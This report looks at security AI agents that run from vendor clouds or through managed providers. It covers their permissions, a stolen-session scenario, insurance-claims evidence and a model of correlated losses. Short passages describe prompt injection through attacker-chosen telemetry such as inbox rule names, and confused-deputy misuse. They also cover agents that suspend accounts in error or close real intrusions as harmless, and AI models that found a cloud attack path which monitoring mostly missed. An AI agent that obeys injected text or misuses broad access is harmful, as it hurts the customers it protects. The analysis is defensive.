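# Security AI run from commercial clouds or by managed service providers: risks of trust, access and dependence

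## What a hosted security AI is and what access it holds

A hosted security AI is a program that investigates signs of intrusion in an organisation's computers and accounts, and can often act against the intruder. It runs on machines that belong to a vendor or a commercial cloud company. Most current ones use a large language model to decide what to examine next. Such a program is a security agent, whether or not a person has to approve its actions. Some organisations buy one directly from its maker, and others get one through a managed security provider, an outside firm that runs monitoring and response for many customers. Either way, the agent has to read a lot of the customer's data and needs the power to shut off accounts and machines, so the customer must trust companies whose systems it does not control.

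### From sensor to containment

An endpoint sensor is security software on a laptop or server that reports activity and can carry out commands. It records which programs start, which files they touch and which addresses they contact. Login services, email systems and cloud platforms keep their own logs. All these records are called telemetry, and they usually go into one searchable store, a security information and event management system (SIEM). Detection rules check the telemetry and raise an alert when something matches. A common example is the "impossible traveller" alert, raised when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

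Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) first triage alerts, separating the few that may need action from the rest. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of AI alert handling, reports that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to threats that anyone needs to act on. For each alert that remains after triage, the analyst gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and, if the intrusion is real, takes a containment action such as isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account.

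Software has long automated parts of security monitoring. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), older monitoring tools compare predefined data streams with fixed thresholds, while agentic tools retain context from one event to the next, check related users and machines, and fetch more logs when a first detection warrants it. Some large companies run such tools themselves. The security chief of a firm with more than 150,000 employees said in an interview for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) that a language-model application already triaged the firm's impossible-traveller alerts.

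Hovor's *Sophos AI Agents* describes two agents that the security firm Sophos uses. The first starts when a detection appears. It extracts the machines, users and processes involved, links duplicates, recognises harmless penetration tests and assigns a severity. Serious cases go to the second agent, which has one part to plan the investigation, one to run the queries, and one to analyse the results and update the case. The cycle repeats until the evidence supports a verdict, a timeline and recommended actions. Sophos's human analysts then check the findings and act. Sophos says the first agent cuts alert noise by more than 60% and the second cuts investigation time by up to half.

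Security AIs vary in how much they do without a person, and the phrase "human oversight" tends to obscure this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has a five-level scale. At "approved autonomy" the machine prepares an action and carries it out only when a person approves that action. At "full autonomy" the machine acts and people find out afterwards, or never. Security staff use the term "human on the loop" for an arrangement between these two, in which the machine acts under supervision and somebody can interrupt it. A Sophos security chief draws this distinction in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*. Some agents cannot act at all. Dropzone AI told ITPro, in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, that its agent only collects evidence and has no permission to change anything in the customer's systems.

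### Three services on sale in 2026

Blackpoint Cyber sells monitoring to managed service providers, the firms that run IT for other businesses. In July 2026 it released an agent that protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. When confidence in a known attack pattern passes a threshold, the agent acts without a human. It suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Everything else goes to a Blackpoint analyst. Fairfield (2026), in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*, reports that Blackpoint spent months comparing the agent's recommendations with its analysts' judgment before letting it act.

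Blackpoint's figures for containment are under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. They are the seller's own, and no rate of mistaken suspensions accompanies them. Nor do its two announcements agree on the training data: one has millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches, while the press release from Blackpoint Cyber (2026), issued the same day, has nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. (Blackpoint is not alone in selling this kind of response. Pondurance advertises an agent that can also revoke the tokens of connected applications and make a user enrol again for multi-factor authentication.)

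CyberProof, a subsidiary of the IT services group UST, runs a managed service for larger organisations that combines agents from Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, the client and CyberProof itself. Maresky, in *Putting AI Agents to Work Without Losing Human Control*, assigns the repeatable work to agents and the approval of high-impact actions to CyberProof's staff. Help Net Security's *CyberProof Agentic MXDR Service brings AI agents to managed detection and response* reports CyberProof's claim that the service handles up to 67% of investigations autonomously, again a seller's figure, and that only the most complex cases reach human analysts. Much of the autonomous work is gathering evidence and closing cases that look harmless. If the software wrongly closes a case, nobody looks at the intrusion, so this work carries risk even though it sounds milder than suspending accounts.

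The third service comes from CrowdStrike, one of the largest makers of endpoint sensors. In September 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced a service in which several agents investigate endpoints, identities, online applications, cloud systems and networks in parallel. The agents reach a single verdict and prepare the response. The customer sets how autonomous each workflow is, from requiring human approval to fully autonomous execution. The multi-agent investigations are still in public preview, according to a longer post from CrowdStrike (2026).

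CrowdStrike's two texts differ on how far memory is shared between customers. The announcement describes a persistent memory "across every agent, investigation, and tenant", where a tenant is one customer's separated share of a system that serves many. The longer post describes shared context that is unique to each organisation. Both can be true if general lessons pass between customers while local records stay with each customer, and the post does distinguish a global learning loop from a local one. It remains unclear exactly what passes between customers, which a buyer would want to settle.

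It also matters whether the person who approves an action works for the customer or the provider. Sophos has its own analysts approve such steps, and promises that they can disable a user's sign-in or end sessions "with no action required by you".

### The parties behind the service

A customer that signs a single contract with a security vendor may depend on a dozen companies. The vendor SentinelOne publishes a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customer data on its behalf, and the version of 13 October 2026 has 19 of them. Amazon and Google provide hosting and storage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI host language models. LevelBlue supplies managed detection and response from ten countries, and Torq automates the handling of alerts. A customer's data does not necessarily reach every firm on the list, since several entries depend on how the customer configures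 the product.

The customer itself can read all its own telemetry and withdraw the permissions it has given. It has to trust everyone further along.

A managed provider reads the telemetry of all its customers and can change whatever each has authorised it to change, such as accounts, mail rules or a laptop's network connection. It has to trust its own staff and the vendor whose product it operates. That vendor writes the endpoint sensor and runs the control plane, the central system that sends instructions and updates to every customer's machines. The vendor can therefore read what its sensors report and change the software on every machine that has one, including machines whose owners deal only with a managed provider and may hardly know the vendor's name. The vendor in turn has to trust the cloud company that hosts it and the company that supplies the agent's AI model.

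The cloud company owns the computers that run the vendor's or provider's systems, but it has no role in the customer's directory and sends no commands to the customer's laptops. Whoever operates a computer can in principle read what passes through its memory, including any credentials stored there, and can switch it off. Encryption, internal controls and contracts restrain a cloud company from doing so, but how far a customer can verify that restraint is a separate question. The cloud company must also trust its own administrators and the makers of its hardware.

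The model company receives whatever the agent puts into its prompts, which may include log lines, user names, machine names and fragments of suspicious email. It cannot suspend an account by itself, but the agent turns the model's output into commands, so changing the model can change what the agent does inside the customer's network, and withdrawing the model can stop the agent from working. The model company often rents its computers from a cloud company, which it then has to trust.

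Real arrangements combine these roles in different ways. In an older description from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, CrowdStrike's assistant runs on Amazon's machines and passes retrieved information to models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. CrowdStrike now also lets customers use their own OpenAI and Anthropic licences, which gives them a direct relationship with the model company. Microsoft can fill nearly every role at once, as the login service, the source of the telemetry, the security vendor, the cloud and the host of the model. The customer then relies on fewer companies but depends more on Microsoft.

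### Four routes in, and what they permit

The endpoint sensor gets its access when the customer installs it. It runs with the operating system's highest privileges, often partly inside the kernel, so that it can see what other programs do and stop them. The control plane sends it commands.

Providers usually get access to online services such as Microsoft 365 through an application permission. An administrator at the customer consents once, and the provider's software can then act under its own identity with no employee signed in. It does this by obtaining tokens, which are digital passes it presents with each request. This is standing access, which remains in force, even when unused, until somebody withdraws the consent. *CrowdStrike launches AI security tools for enterprises* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one alternative, in which short-lived tokens give an agent only the access each task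 needs.

On cloud platforms, the customer can create a role in its own account and let the provider's account assume it. The provider's software then obtains temporary credentials whenever it needs them. The fourth route is delegated administration, in which the provider's employees sign in through their own company and hold administrator roles in many customers' tenants. This is convenient for the provider, but an intruder could use the same access to reach those customers. Blackpoint itself warns that one scripted operation through a managed provider's cloud tools can put hundreds of clients at risk.

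Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, applies to all four routes. Two providers publish enough detail to show it in practice. Attic Security's *What permissions does your MDR require?* covers reading and acting in a Microsoft tenant ("MDR" is managed detection and response), and Secureworks' *Permissions Used by XDR for Microsoft 365 and Azure Integrations* covers collecting data. The last column below lists misuses that the scope of each permission would allow, not incidents at either firm.

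| Function | Permission | Published by | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read login and audit records | AuditLog.Read.All | Both | Learn who works where, when and with what rights |
| Read the staff directory | Directory.Read.All | Secureworks | Choose targets for impersonation |
| Read events about detected sensitive data | ActivityFeed.ReadDlp | Secureworks | Locate the most valuable files |
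| Maintain detection rules | CustomDetections.ReadWrite.All | Attic Security | Switch off the rule that would reveal an intruder |
| Update incidents | SecurityIncident.ReadWrite.All | Attic Security | Mark a real intrusion as a false alarm |
| Isolate a device | Machine.Isolate | Attic Security | Cut off many machines at once |
| End a user's sessions | User.RevokeSessions.All | Attic Security | Sign out the whole workforce repeatedly |
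| Reset a password | User.ReadWrite.All | Attic Security | Lock staff out or take over their accounts |
| Disable a malicious inbox rule | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Attic Security | Create a rule that forwards mail |
| Disable a malicious mail-routing rule | Exchange.ManageAsApp with a limited Exchange role | Attic Security | Redirect or block the organisation's mail |

Attic Security asks for 27 permissions, 17 of them read-only. It requests neither the content of mailboxes nor full administrative rights. The list looks careful by industry standards, but the permissions are much broader than the tasks. The agent may need to disable one employee's inbox rule, while the permission covers everyone's mailbox settings. The provider cannot open a message, but a forwarding rule would send messages to whoever set it up, if the customer's mail policy allows external forwarding. A provider can follow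 least privilege as far as Microsoft's categories allow and still hold a great deal of power.

Outsiders can also exploit that power without stealing it. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Suppose a provider's software can enter the cloud accounts of customers A and B, and B registers A's role as its own. If the software does not check that the role belongs to B, it will fetch A's data and show it to B. Attackers can also trick an agent that reads language through prompt injection, which means planting text in data the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. Security telemetry is full of text that attackers choose, such as file names, email subjects and the names of inbox rules.

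### A stolen session from start to finish

Suppose a payroll clerk enters a password and a one-time code on a fake page that relays both to the real Microsoft login. The login succeeds, and the attacker copies what Microsoft sends back. According to Microsoft's guidance, an application receives an access token, which lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens without another login. A browser receives session cookies that serve a similar purpose. Any of these works for whoever holds it, so the attacker no longer needs the password or the code.

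The attacker opens the clerk's mailbox from another country and adds a rule that hides replies from the bank. Microsoft's systems log both events. The provider's software uses its read permissions to collect the records, which are the first data to leave the customer's tenant. They include the clerk's name, the times of the events, the network addresses and the type of device. A detection rule then fires, and the agent requests more data, perhaps the clerk's login history, other alerts and the text of the new inbox rule. It sends a selection to a language model that may run at a different company in a different cloud. The customer's data has now reached the managed provider, probably a separate security vendor, one or two cloud companies and a model company.

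The model's answer supports the conclusion that the account is compromised. An agent with Blackpoint's powers then suspends the account, forces a new password and ends the sessions, while an agent like Sophos's would send a recommendation to an analyst. To end the sessions, the agent sends Microsoft one request. Microsoft's system then resets a date on the user's record, which invalidates every refresh token and browser cookie issued before that date. Microsoft warns of a delay of a few minutes.

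Even then, the attacker still has the access token. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, treats access tokens as impossible to revoke, so they stay valid until they expire. Microsoft partly addresses this with continuous access evaluation, in which the login service signals Exchange, Teams and some other services to reject a user's tokens before they expire. Disabling an account, resetting a password and revoking sessions all trigger the signal, which can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

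The security firm ERNW measured the delay in Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). SharePoint and Teams mostly cut the user off within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, which holds the clerk's mail, often took up to five minutes. ERNW took three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these results are only indicative. Of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could check, 33 supported the mechanism. Before the shutdown, an attacker with a stolen refresh token could also request an ordinary access token that the mechanism does not cover.

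A containment time of 21 seconds is therefore probably best read as the time the agent needs to send its commands, since the intruder may keep some access for minutes or, in the worst cases, an hour or more. Microsoft also cannot directly end a session that a separate application, such as a payroll website, has issued under its own rules, and the session-ending request has no effect on guests from other organisations, who sign in through their own employer.

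If the agent was wrong and the clerk was only travelling, restoring the clerk's access is slow too. Microsoft says that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to register that an account is active again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

Parties in this chain could abuse their positions in different ways. The managed provider's staff, or anyone who steals the provider's application credential, could reset the clerk's password and log in, or do the same to any other account the permission covers. If the security vendor's platform issues the commands, the vendor or anyone who breaks into its systems could do this too. An untrustworthy cloud operator could try to steal the credential from the machine that holds it. The model company has no credential, but a faulty or manipulated model could return the wrong verdict. Even a sound model could do so if it reads an inbox rule whose name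 contains instructions from the attacker. Microsoft needs none of these permissions because it runs the login service.

### Where the positions part

This arrangement creates three risks. The first is misuse of access by a provider's employee, an intruder in the provider's systems or an AI agent that acts wrongly. The second is exposure of data, because telemetry describes an organisation's people and weak points in detail and passes through several companies. The third is dependence, because a customer that has handed over its monitoring may be unable to defend itself when the service fails, changes or ends.

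Almost everyone accepts that these risks exist, but people disagree about how large they are compared with the alternative, which for many organisations is a small team with no overnight cover. Supporters of hosting and critics of broad outside access disagree about whether a specialist's speed and skill outweigh the danger of many customers sharing one point of failure, and whether an AI agent makes that danger worse than human analysts with the same permissions already did. They also disagree about how far a customer can narrow the agent's permissions before it becomes useless, and whether anyone outside a provider can check what happens there. Those who would run the system themselves raise the harder question of whether an organisation can keep enough skill and equipment of its own to carry on without the provider, and what that would cost.

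## The case for hosting and outsourcing

Few small organisations can staff round-the-clock network monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even before allowing for holidays and illness. Schneier's *The Case for Outsourcing Security* (2002) put the figure at five full-time employees, plus supervisors and specialists. Schneier thought that keeping these people would be even harder than paying for them. A single organisation comes under serious attack so rarely that its analysts are bored for weeks and then panic for a few hours. A provider that watches hundreds of networks can give analysts steady practice and spread the cost of following new vulnerabilities and attack tools over all its customers.

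Outsourced monitoring can cover the nights and weekends, when many ransomware attacks happen. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), an insurer's analysis of its own claims, puts two-thirds of attacks by the ransomware group Akira in those hours. That alone does not show that attackers choose them, since an office that opens for 50 hours a week is closed for 70% of the week. Adam's *ROI の定量化*, a Sophos article on insurance claims, puts the share at 91% for ransomware attacks in general, which does suggest choice. Either way, a team that works office hours is absent for most attacks, and many Akira intruders began encrypting within hours or minutes of getting in. At-Bay describes one who used stolen credentials to probe 126 machines at 2:10 a.m. Its monitoring team noticed within 10 minutes and contained the attack within 15. At-Bay sells this service and chose the example, but few two-person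 IT departments could respond as quickly at that hour.

Schneier presented outsourcing mainly as a way to save money. Forrester's *Misconceptions about outsourcing security* argues instead that many companies end up spending more and accept it because they gain abilities they lacked, such as overnight cover. Both can be right, because outsourcing costs less than hiring five analysts but can still raise spending at small firms, most of which never had that many.

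### How pooled telemetry helps

Supporters of hosting also argue that a provider can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. *Securing Edge Networks with Securebox* (2017) describes a simple research version of this idea. Separate networks send traffic information to a central service, which detects an attack in one network and sends the others rules to block the same attackers.

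With a modern provider, the process might start with a login to the payroll clerk's account from an unfamiliar address. The provider's software converts every customer's login records to a common format, so it can look for the same address elsewhere. Suppose that a harmless address has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up at any given customer on a given day. The chance that it turns up at five or more of 500 unrelated customers on the same day is then about one in 6,000. A customer with only its own logs would see one unfamiliar address and could not tell a traveller from a campaign. (The calculation fails if the address belongs to a popular VPN service, so the provider has to know about those.)

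An analyst or agent then investigates one of the five cases and finds the inbox rule that hides replies from the bank. The provider writes a detection rule based on the combination, sends it to every customer and searches everyone's stored telemetry for earlier victims. A customer that ran its own system would have to learn about the attack, write or obtain a rule, and install it.

The benefit of sharing detections depends heavily on the number of customers. Suppose an attacker tries one method on a series of organisations, and each has a 20% chance of noticing. If 100 organisations defend themselves separately, 80 will miss the attack on average. If the first detection protects everyone later in the series, only about four will miss it. With five organisations, sharing only reduces the average from four misses to 2.7. These figures assume that the attacker keeps using the same method and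 that a new detection rule reaches the other customers before the next attack. An attacker who strikes all 100 at once leaves no time to share a rule. A faulty rule would also reach every customer just as quickly.

Security updates can be delivered without hosting, and antivirus companies have sent them to customers' own machines for decades. Comparing raw records from different organisations, however, requires somewhere to bring them together. *Privacy Preserving Architectures for Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (2016) argues that, for previously unknown attacks, analysis inside one organisation gives only local context, while finding botnets or internet-wide scans takes data from several.

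Organisations could share alerts without a provider, but they have reasons not to. According to *TRIDEnT* (2019), sharing lets competitors benefit from a firm's investment in detection, and even anonymised alerts can leak information. In many models of alert sharing, the equilibrium is for every organisation to try to use others' alerts without contributing its own. A provider avoids this problem because each customer contributes by having its network monitored.

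Cryptography can also help keep data private. *Privacy Preserving Architectures for Collaborative Intrusion Detection* describes a design that splits each record among several servers, which can jointly find the most common items without any one server seeing the full input. This works for counting, but an agent that has to decide whether a payroll clerk's login was genuine needs to read the clerk's records.

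### What Schneier and Rowe assumed

Schneier had a commercial interest in outsourcing. SearchSecurity's *Schneier* identifies him as founder and chief technology officer of Counterpane, a managed security firm, and his essay lists Counterpane among the providers with a sound business. But the essay recommends less outsourcing than its title suggests. Schneier wanted companies to outsource monitoring, vulnerability scanning and expert advice, but keep management in-house. Two firms that managed security systems for customers, Salinas and Pilot, had recently gone out of business and left those customers stranded. He also warned against buying management and monitoring from the same firm, which might quietly fix a problem without telling the customer.

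*Outsourcing Information Security*, a later economic theory paper, supports that warning. When one provider handles both prevention and detection, the contract gives it a significant disincentive to put effort into detection, because every breach it finds is also evidence that its prevention failed. Splitting the work between two providers eases this problem but creates another misalignment of incentives. The result matters for current products because one vendor often supplies both the sensor that should block an attack and the agent that decides whether one took place.

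Schneier's conclusion assumes that human analysts do the monitoring, that attacks on any one organisation are rare, and that lessons from one customer apply to others. It also assumes that customers can choose a good provider, although Schneier concedes that outsiders struggle to tell good security from bad. AI agents weaken the first assumption, because an organisation whose software triages alerts may need fewer than five people. An agent that suspends accounts also does more than monitor, and its work is closer to the management that Schneier told companies to keep in-house.

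Rowe (2007), in *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*, argued that one firm's decision to outsource security may benefit two groups of outsiders. The provider's other customers gain because the provider learns from the new customer's network and incidents. Everyone else on the internet gains slightly because better-protected firms are less likely to pass attacks on. The argument is conceptual, with no equations and no estimate of the size of the effects, and the accompanying data come from only 36 firms.

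Rowe then considered three ways a firm might change its spending. If it spends as much as before, it becomes more secure, and both groups of outsiders benefit. If it spends only enough to keep its old level of security, it saves money and the provider's other customers still benefit. If it cuts spending further, its own security falls, but Rowe still expected small benefits for others through what the provider learns. The analysis of this third case seems incomplete. Rowe counts the firm's lower chance of spreading attacks as a public benefit in the first case, so a higher chance should count as a cost in the third, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Rowe thought the third case unlikely because people usually buy more of something when its price falls, but acknowledged that security differs from ordinary goods and that no study had measured how outsourcing changed spending.

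The argument assumes that outsourcing buys more security per dollar and that the provider does the work. Rowe acknowledged that a customer can hardly tell when its provider is slacking, because breaches happen even under a diligent one. He also identified two effects that count against outsourcing. Attackers may move on to less protected firms, as burglars may when one house in a street gets an alarm, and a provider that holds many customers' data becomes a more attractive target.

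The growth of outsourcing does not prove that it improves security. As an alternative to the usual motives of cost and quality, Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2017) explain firms' decisions to outsource by competition between firms and the effect of one firm's security risks on others. If they are right, firms might outsource even where it does not improve their security.

### What insurance claims show

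Insurers pay when security fails, so their records are a good source of evidence, but firms that sell monitoring produced some of the most favourable comparisons.

Sophos commissioned the most detailed study from the research company Vanson Bourne. The headline result in Sophos' *Quantifying ROI* (2025) is that users of managed detection and response (MDR) claim 97.5% less on insurance than organisations with endpoint protection alone. According to Adam, the sample was 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees, which had made 282 claims after cyberattacks. A third group, between these two, had endpoint detection and response (EDR) or the broader XDR, tools that record activity and let a customer's own staff investigate and respond.

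| Protection at the time of the attack | Organisations | Claims | Median claim | Fully recovered within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection only | 63 | 83 | $3 million | 18% |
| EDR or XDR without a managed service | 109 | 129 | $500,000 | 27% |
| Managed detection and response | 60 | 70 | $75,000 | 47% |

The fair test of outsourcing is to compare the last two rows, which differ nearly sevenfold. The headline uses the fortyfold gap between the first and last rows. Vanson Bourne's regression controlled for industry, size, type of insurance, security posture and the status of the claim, but it could not correct for the sample including only organisations that had made a claim. If MDR customers are more likely to claim for small incidents, their median claim would be lower even if they handled attacks no better. The study also misses any claims that MDR prevented altogether.

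The recovery figures are also odd. For a typical large ransomware attack, the model predicts recovery in three days with MDR, 40 with endpoint protection only and 55 with EDR or XDR. Sophos suggests that organisations with powerful tools sometimes try to fix the problem themselves and call for help too late. The groups may also differ in ways the regression did not capture. The study left out claims caused by an outage at a security vendor, and such losses are a major part of the case against hosting.

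At-Bay has far more data, over 100,000 policy years, but publishes a less detailed comparison. About 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product, and every victim that avoided full encryption also had round-the-clock MDR. At-Bay does not report how many victims avoided full encryption, or how many had MDR and were encrypted anyway. It says that none of its own MDR customers filed an Akira claim in 2025, but not how many such customers it had or how many of them used the SonicWall remote-access devices present in 86% of Akira attacks. Its security chief for customers told Help Net Security, in *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, that MDR has "no close substitute", but then said that an effective EDR tool gives "almost the same level of protection".

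According to Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies*, the insurer Coalition found in 2024 that businesses with an MDR provider had half the median response time. Coalition gives these businesses a discount that it refuses to those with unmanaged EDR. The discount is better evidence than marketing material because Coalition has its own money at stake. However, the discount would make sense for Coalition even if MDR did nothing, provided that careful companies are the ones that buy it.

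*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the broker Marsh McLennan, compares questionnaire answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it divides the incident rate among organisations without the measure by the rate among those with it. A security operations centre with basic alerting scored 2.19, so organisations without one had just over twice the rate of incidents. But the question covered in-house and outsourced centres together, so the result supports monitoring without favouring outsourcing. The paper also tests each measure in isolation, and the unusual 12% of respondents without such a centre probably neglected other security measures too.

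Marsh McLennan's 2025 update suggests that how organisations run their defences matters. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of endpoint detection and response (EDR) had risen from 82% to 91%, so having it no longer distinguished one firm from another. Security operations centres with round-the-clock staff and current threat intelligence had markedly better results than basic ones. Small organisations are the least likely to be able to run such a centre alone.

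*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies from industry and academia, gives hosting some indirect support by linking cloud email to fewer insurance claims. It also shows how selection can mislead. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does not help restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that the better-run organisations that used it also had working backups. Buyers of MDR may well differ from other firms in the same way.

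Taken together, the claims data make it likely that skilled monitoring day and night reduces losses, but they offer almost no evidence that an outside team does better than an equally staffed internal one. That comparison matters a great deal to a large bank, but hardly at all to a firm with 80 employees, which would not have such an internal team anyway.

### What a strong model adds

Hosting also lets customers rent computing power. The most capable language models need specialised hardware, which few organisations own and most would leave idle for much of the day. The models' makers also generally offer them only as a hosted service. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried several of them on its own cloud platform. The exercise used a staging environment,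 a separate copy of the platform with no real data, and assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine.

AISI's staff first had a coding agent review the source code. This was easy to set up and produced the most reports of serious faults, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Senior engineers spent so long sorting them that this became the most labour-intensive method. The staff then let an agent probe the live environment by itself, and separately had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The second and third methods both found the same unexpected weakness in how the platform separated its users. By chaining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the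 attack for less than £150 in usage fees, and the models cost under £1,000 for the whole project.

The monitoring performed less well. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a lightweight sensor on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI says this system caught "some of the aggressive behaviour", so it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the attack in time.

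This is good evidence that renting a strong model can be worth the money, and that ordinary alerting may miss an attacker who has one. It is weaker evidence about outsourcing, because the models looked for faults and did not have to judge whether a live alert was real. AISI's own experts also directed the models and checked the results, and no provider needed standing access to AISI's production systems. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, so a customer may not need the best one.

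### Evidence on total harm

Hosting could lower the average customer's risk and still increase total harm if it occasionally causes a very large loss. Suppose it reduces expected losses from $10,000 to $6,000 a year for each of 10,000 customers, saving $40 million a year. If a failure at the provider would cost those customers $1 billion in total, hosting saves money overall only if the yearly chance of such a failure is below 4%. At exactly 4%, where hosting only breaks even, there is still an 82% chance that five years of claims data would contain no such failure, and a study of those data would make hosting look like an obvious success.

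Better evidence would have to separate shared losses from isolated ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) did this for insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, using a language model to read the claim descriptions. It linked more than 5,000 claims to over 150 shared events. The researchers checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four labelling errors. They checked another 300 claims and found no isolated claim wrongly labelled as shared. If insurers also recorded who monitored each victim and whose software was involved, analysts could weigh the attacks that providers stop against the losses that providers cause or spread. Analysts would need to include outages and wrongful lockouts in the count.

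Careful and careless buyers differ, so measuring the effect of monitoring requires an experiment. An insurer could offer free monitoring to a random half of its unmonitored policyholders and follow all of them, whether or not they make a claim. To find out whether attackers move on to other firms, the insurer would also have to vary the share of monitored firms between industries or regions and track the losses of the firms left out. At-Bay's account of Akira suggests that monitoring would displace few of that group's attacks, since it attacked whoever had a SonicWall device. Criminals who compare potential victims before choosing one might be more likely to move on.

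## The case against broad outside access, and the record of provider breaches

Critics of broad outside access worry about what happens when a provider is breached, even if they accept that a good provider makes its average customer safer. If a provider can disable accounts and run commands at a thousand organisations, an intruder who breaches it could do the same at all of them. Those customers have little influence over how well the provider protects itself.

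### From shared flaws to shared access

An older version of this argument concerns software. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so one flaw exposed nearly all of them. They thought an attack could threaten a whole society either by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or by spreading from machine to machine, as the Slammer and Nimda worms had done. A worm spreads fast when nearly every machine runs the same software. Spare machines protect against random faults but are useless against an attack that works on all of them. Variety helps, as it does for a farmer who grows more than one crop. The paper proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

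A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the paper, but said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. One of them, Schneier, had written an essay a year earlier that recommended outsourcing monitoring but not management. The two positions are compatible, because a firm that only monitors systems can do less damage than one that also controls them.

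Hosted security combines the two dangers. A provider is a unique target, and an intruder who gains its access can move from customer to customer as easily as a worm. But supporters of hosting can find an answer in the same paper. Geer and colleagues thought that society could concentrate its defences around targets that are few and identifiable, and that the worst exposure lay at the edges of the network, among people with little skill. Moving a small firm's defence to a specialist fits that view, provided the specialist guards itself in proportion to what it holds.

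In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Patrick Opet (2025), shifted the argument from shared flaws to shared access. He recalled that companies used to run software in many separate environments, which limited how far one breach could spread. They also kept layers between outsiders and their internal systems, such as a website or interface that passed on only what it was supposed to. Modern integrations often skip those layers. The customer approves a token, and the outside service uses it to connect directly to the mail system or database. In Opet's example, anyone who takes over an AI calendar assistant with a "read only" role in corporate email can read the company's mail.

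Opet also complained that some suppliers gain privileged access without clear consent, and that they rely on "fourth parties", their own suppliers, which the customer may never have heard of. Over the previous three years, incidents at suppliers had forced JPMorgan Chase to cut off some of those suppliers.

The objection applies more strongly to a security agent, which needs far more power than a calendar assistant. In the letter, Opet wanted companies to reject these integrations until suppliers offered better ones, but he did not call for an end to hosted services. He listed customer self-hosting and running a supplier's software in the customer's own cloud account among the remedies already available. JPMorgan Chase is big enough to make such demands, while a firm with 80 employees mostly has to choose from existing products.

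### A model of correlated losses

A simple model shows how a provider can make every customer safer but the worst year much worse. In the model, 1,000 organisations defend themselves, and each has a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, independently of the others. On average, 20 of them suffer one each year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Nearly every year therefore has between 10 and 30 compromises.

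Now suppose that all 1,000 move to one provider. Its skill cuts each organisation's own risk to 0.5%, but each year there is also a 0.5% chance that an intruder takes over the provider and, through it, every customer. About five organisations are compromised in 199 years out of 200, and all 1,000 in the remaining year. The average is 0.995 × 5 + 0.005 × 1,000, or just under 10, which is half of what it was. The standard deviation is about 70, and almost all of it comes from the rare year, when 995 more organisations are compromised than in the other years (995 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 70).

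| Arrangement for 1,000 organisations | Average losses a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each defends itself | 20 | 4.4 |
| One provider, with a 0.5% chance of a fall that takes every customer | 10 | 70 |
| Two independent providers with 500 customers each, and the same chance for each | 10 | 50 |
| One provider, with a 5% chance of a fall that takes a tenth of its customers | 10 | 22 |

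The third row is roughly the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues wanted. It keeps the average loss the same, doubles the chance that some provider is breached in a given year and halves the damage when one is. This only works if the providers are breached independently, which is doubtful if both rent from the same cloud company and query the same AI model. The fourth row describes a provider that separates its customers well. It could be breached ten times as often for the same average loss, and its worst year would still be far less damaging.

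A single customer should sign up, because its own risk drops from 2% to about 1% and it has little reason to care about the standard deviation. The standard deviation matters more to insurers, governments and anyone else who relies on many of these organisations at once, because each loss probably costs more when many happen together. Incident responders are overbooked, and the firm that customers would normally call has itself been breached. In this model, if each loss in a mass compromise costs more than about three times as much as an isolated one, hosting does more expected harm than self-defence, even though it halves the number of victims.

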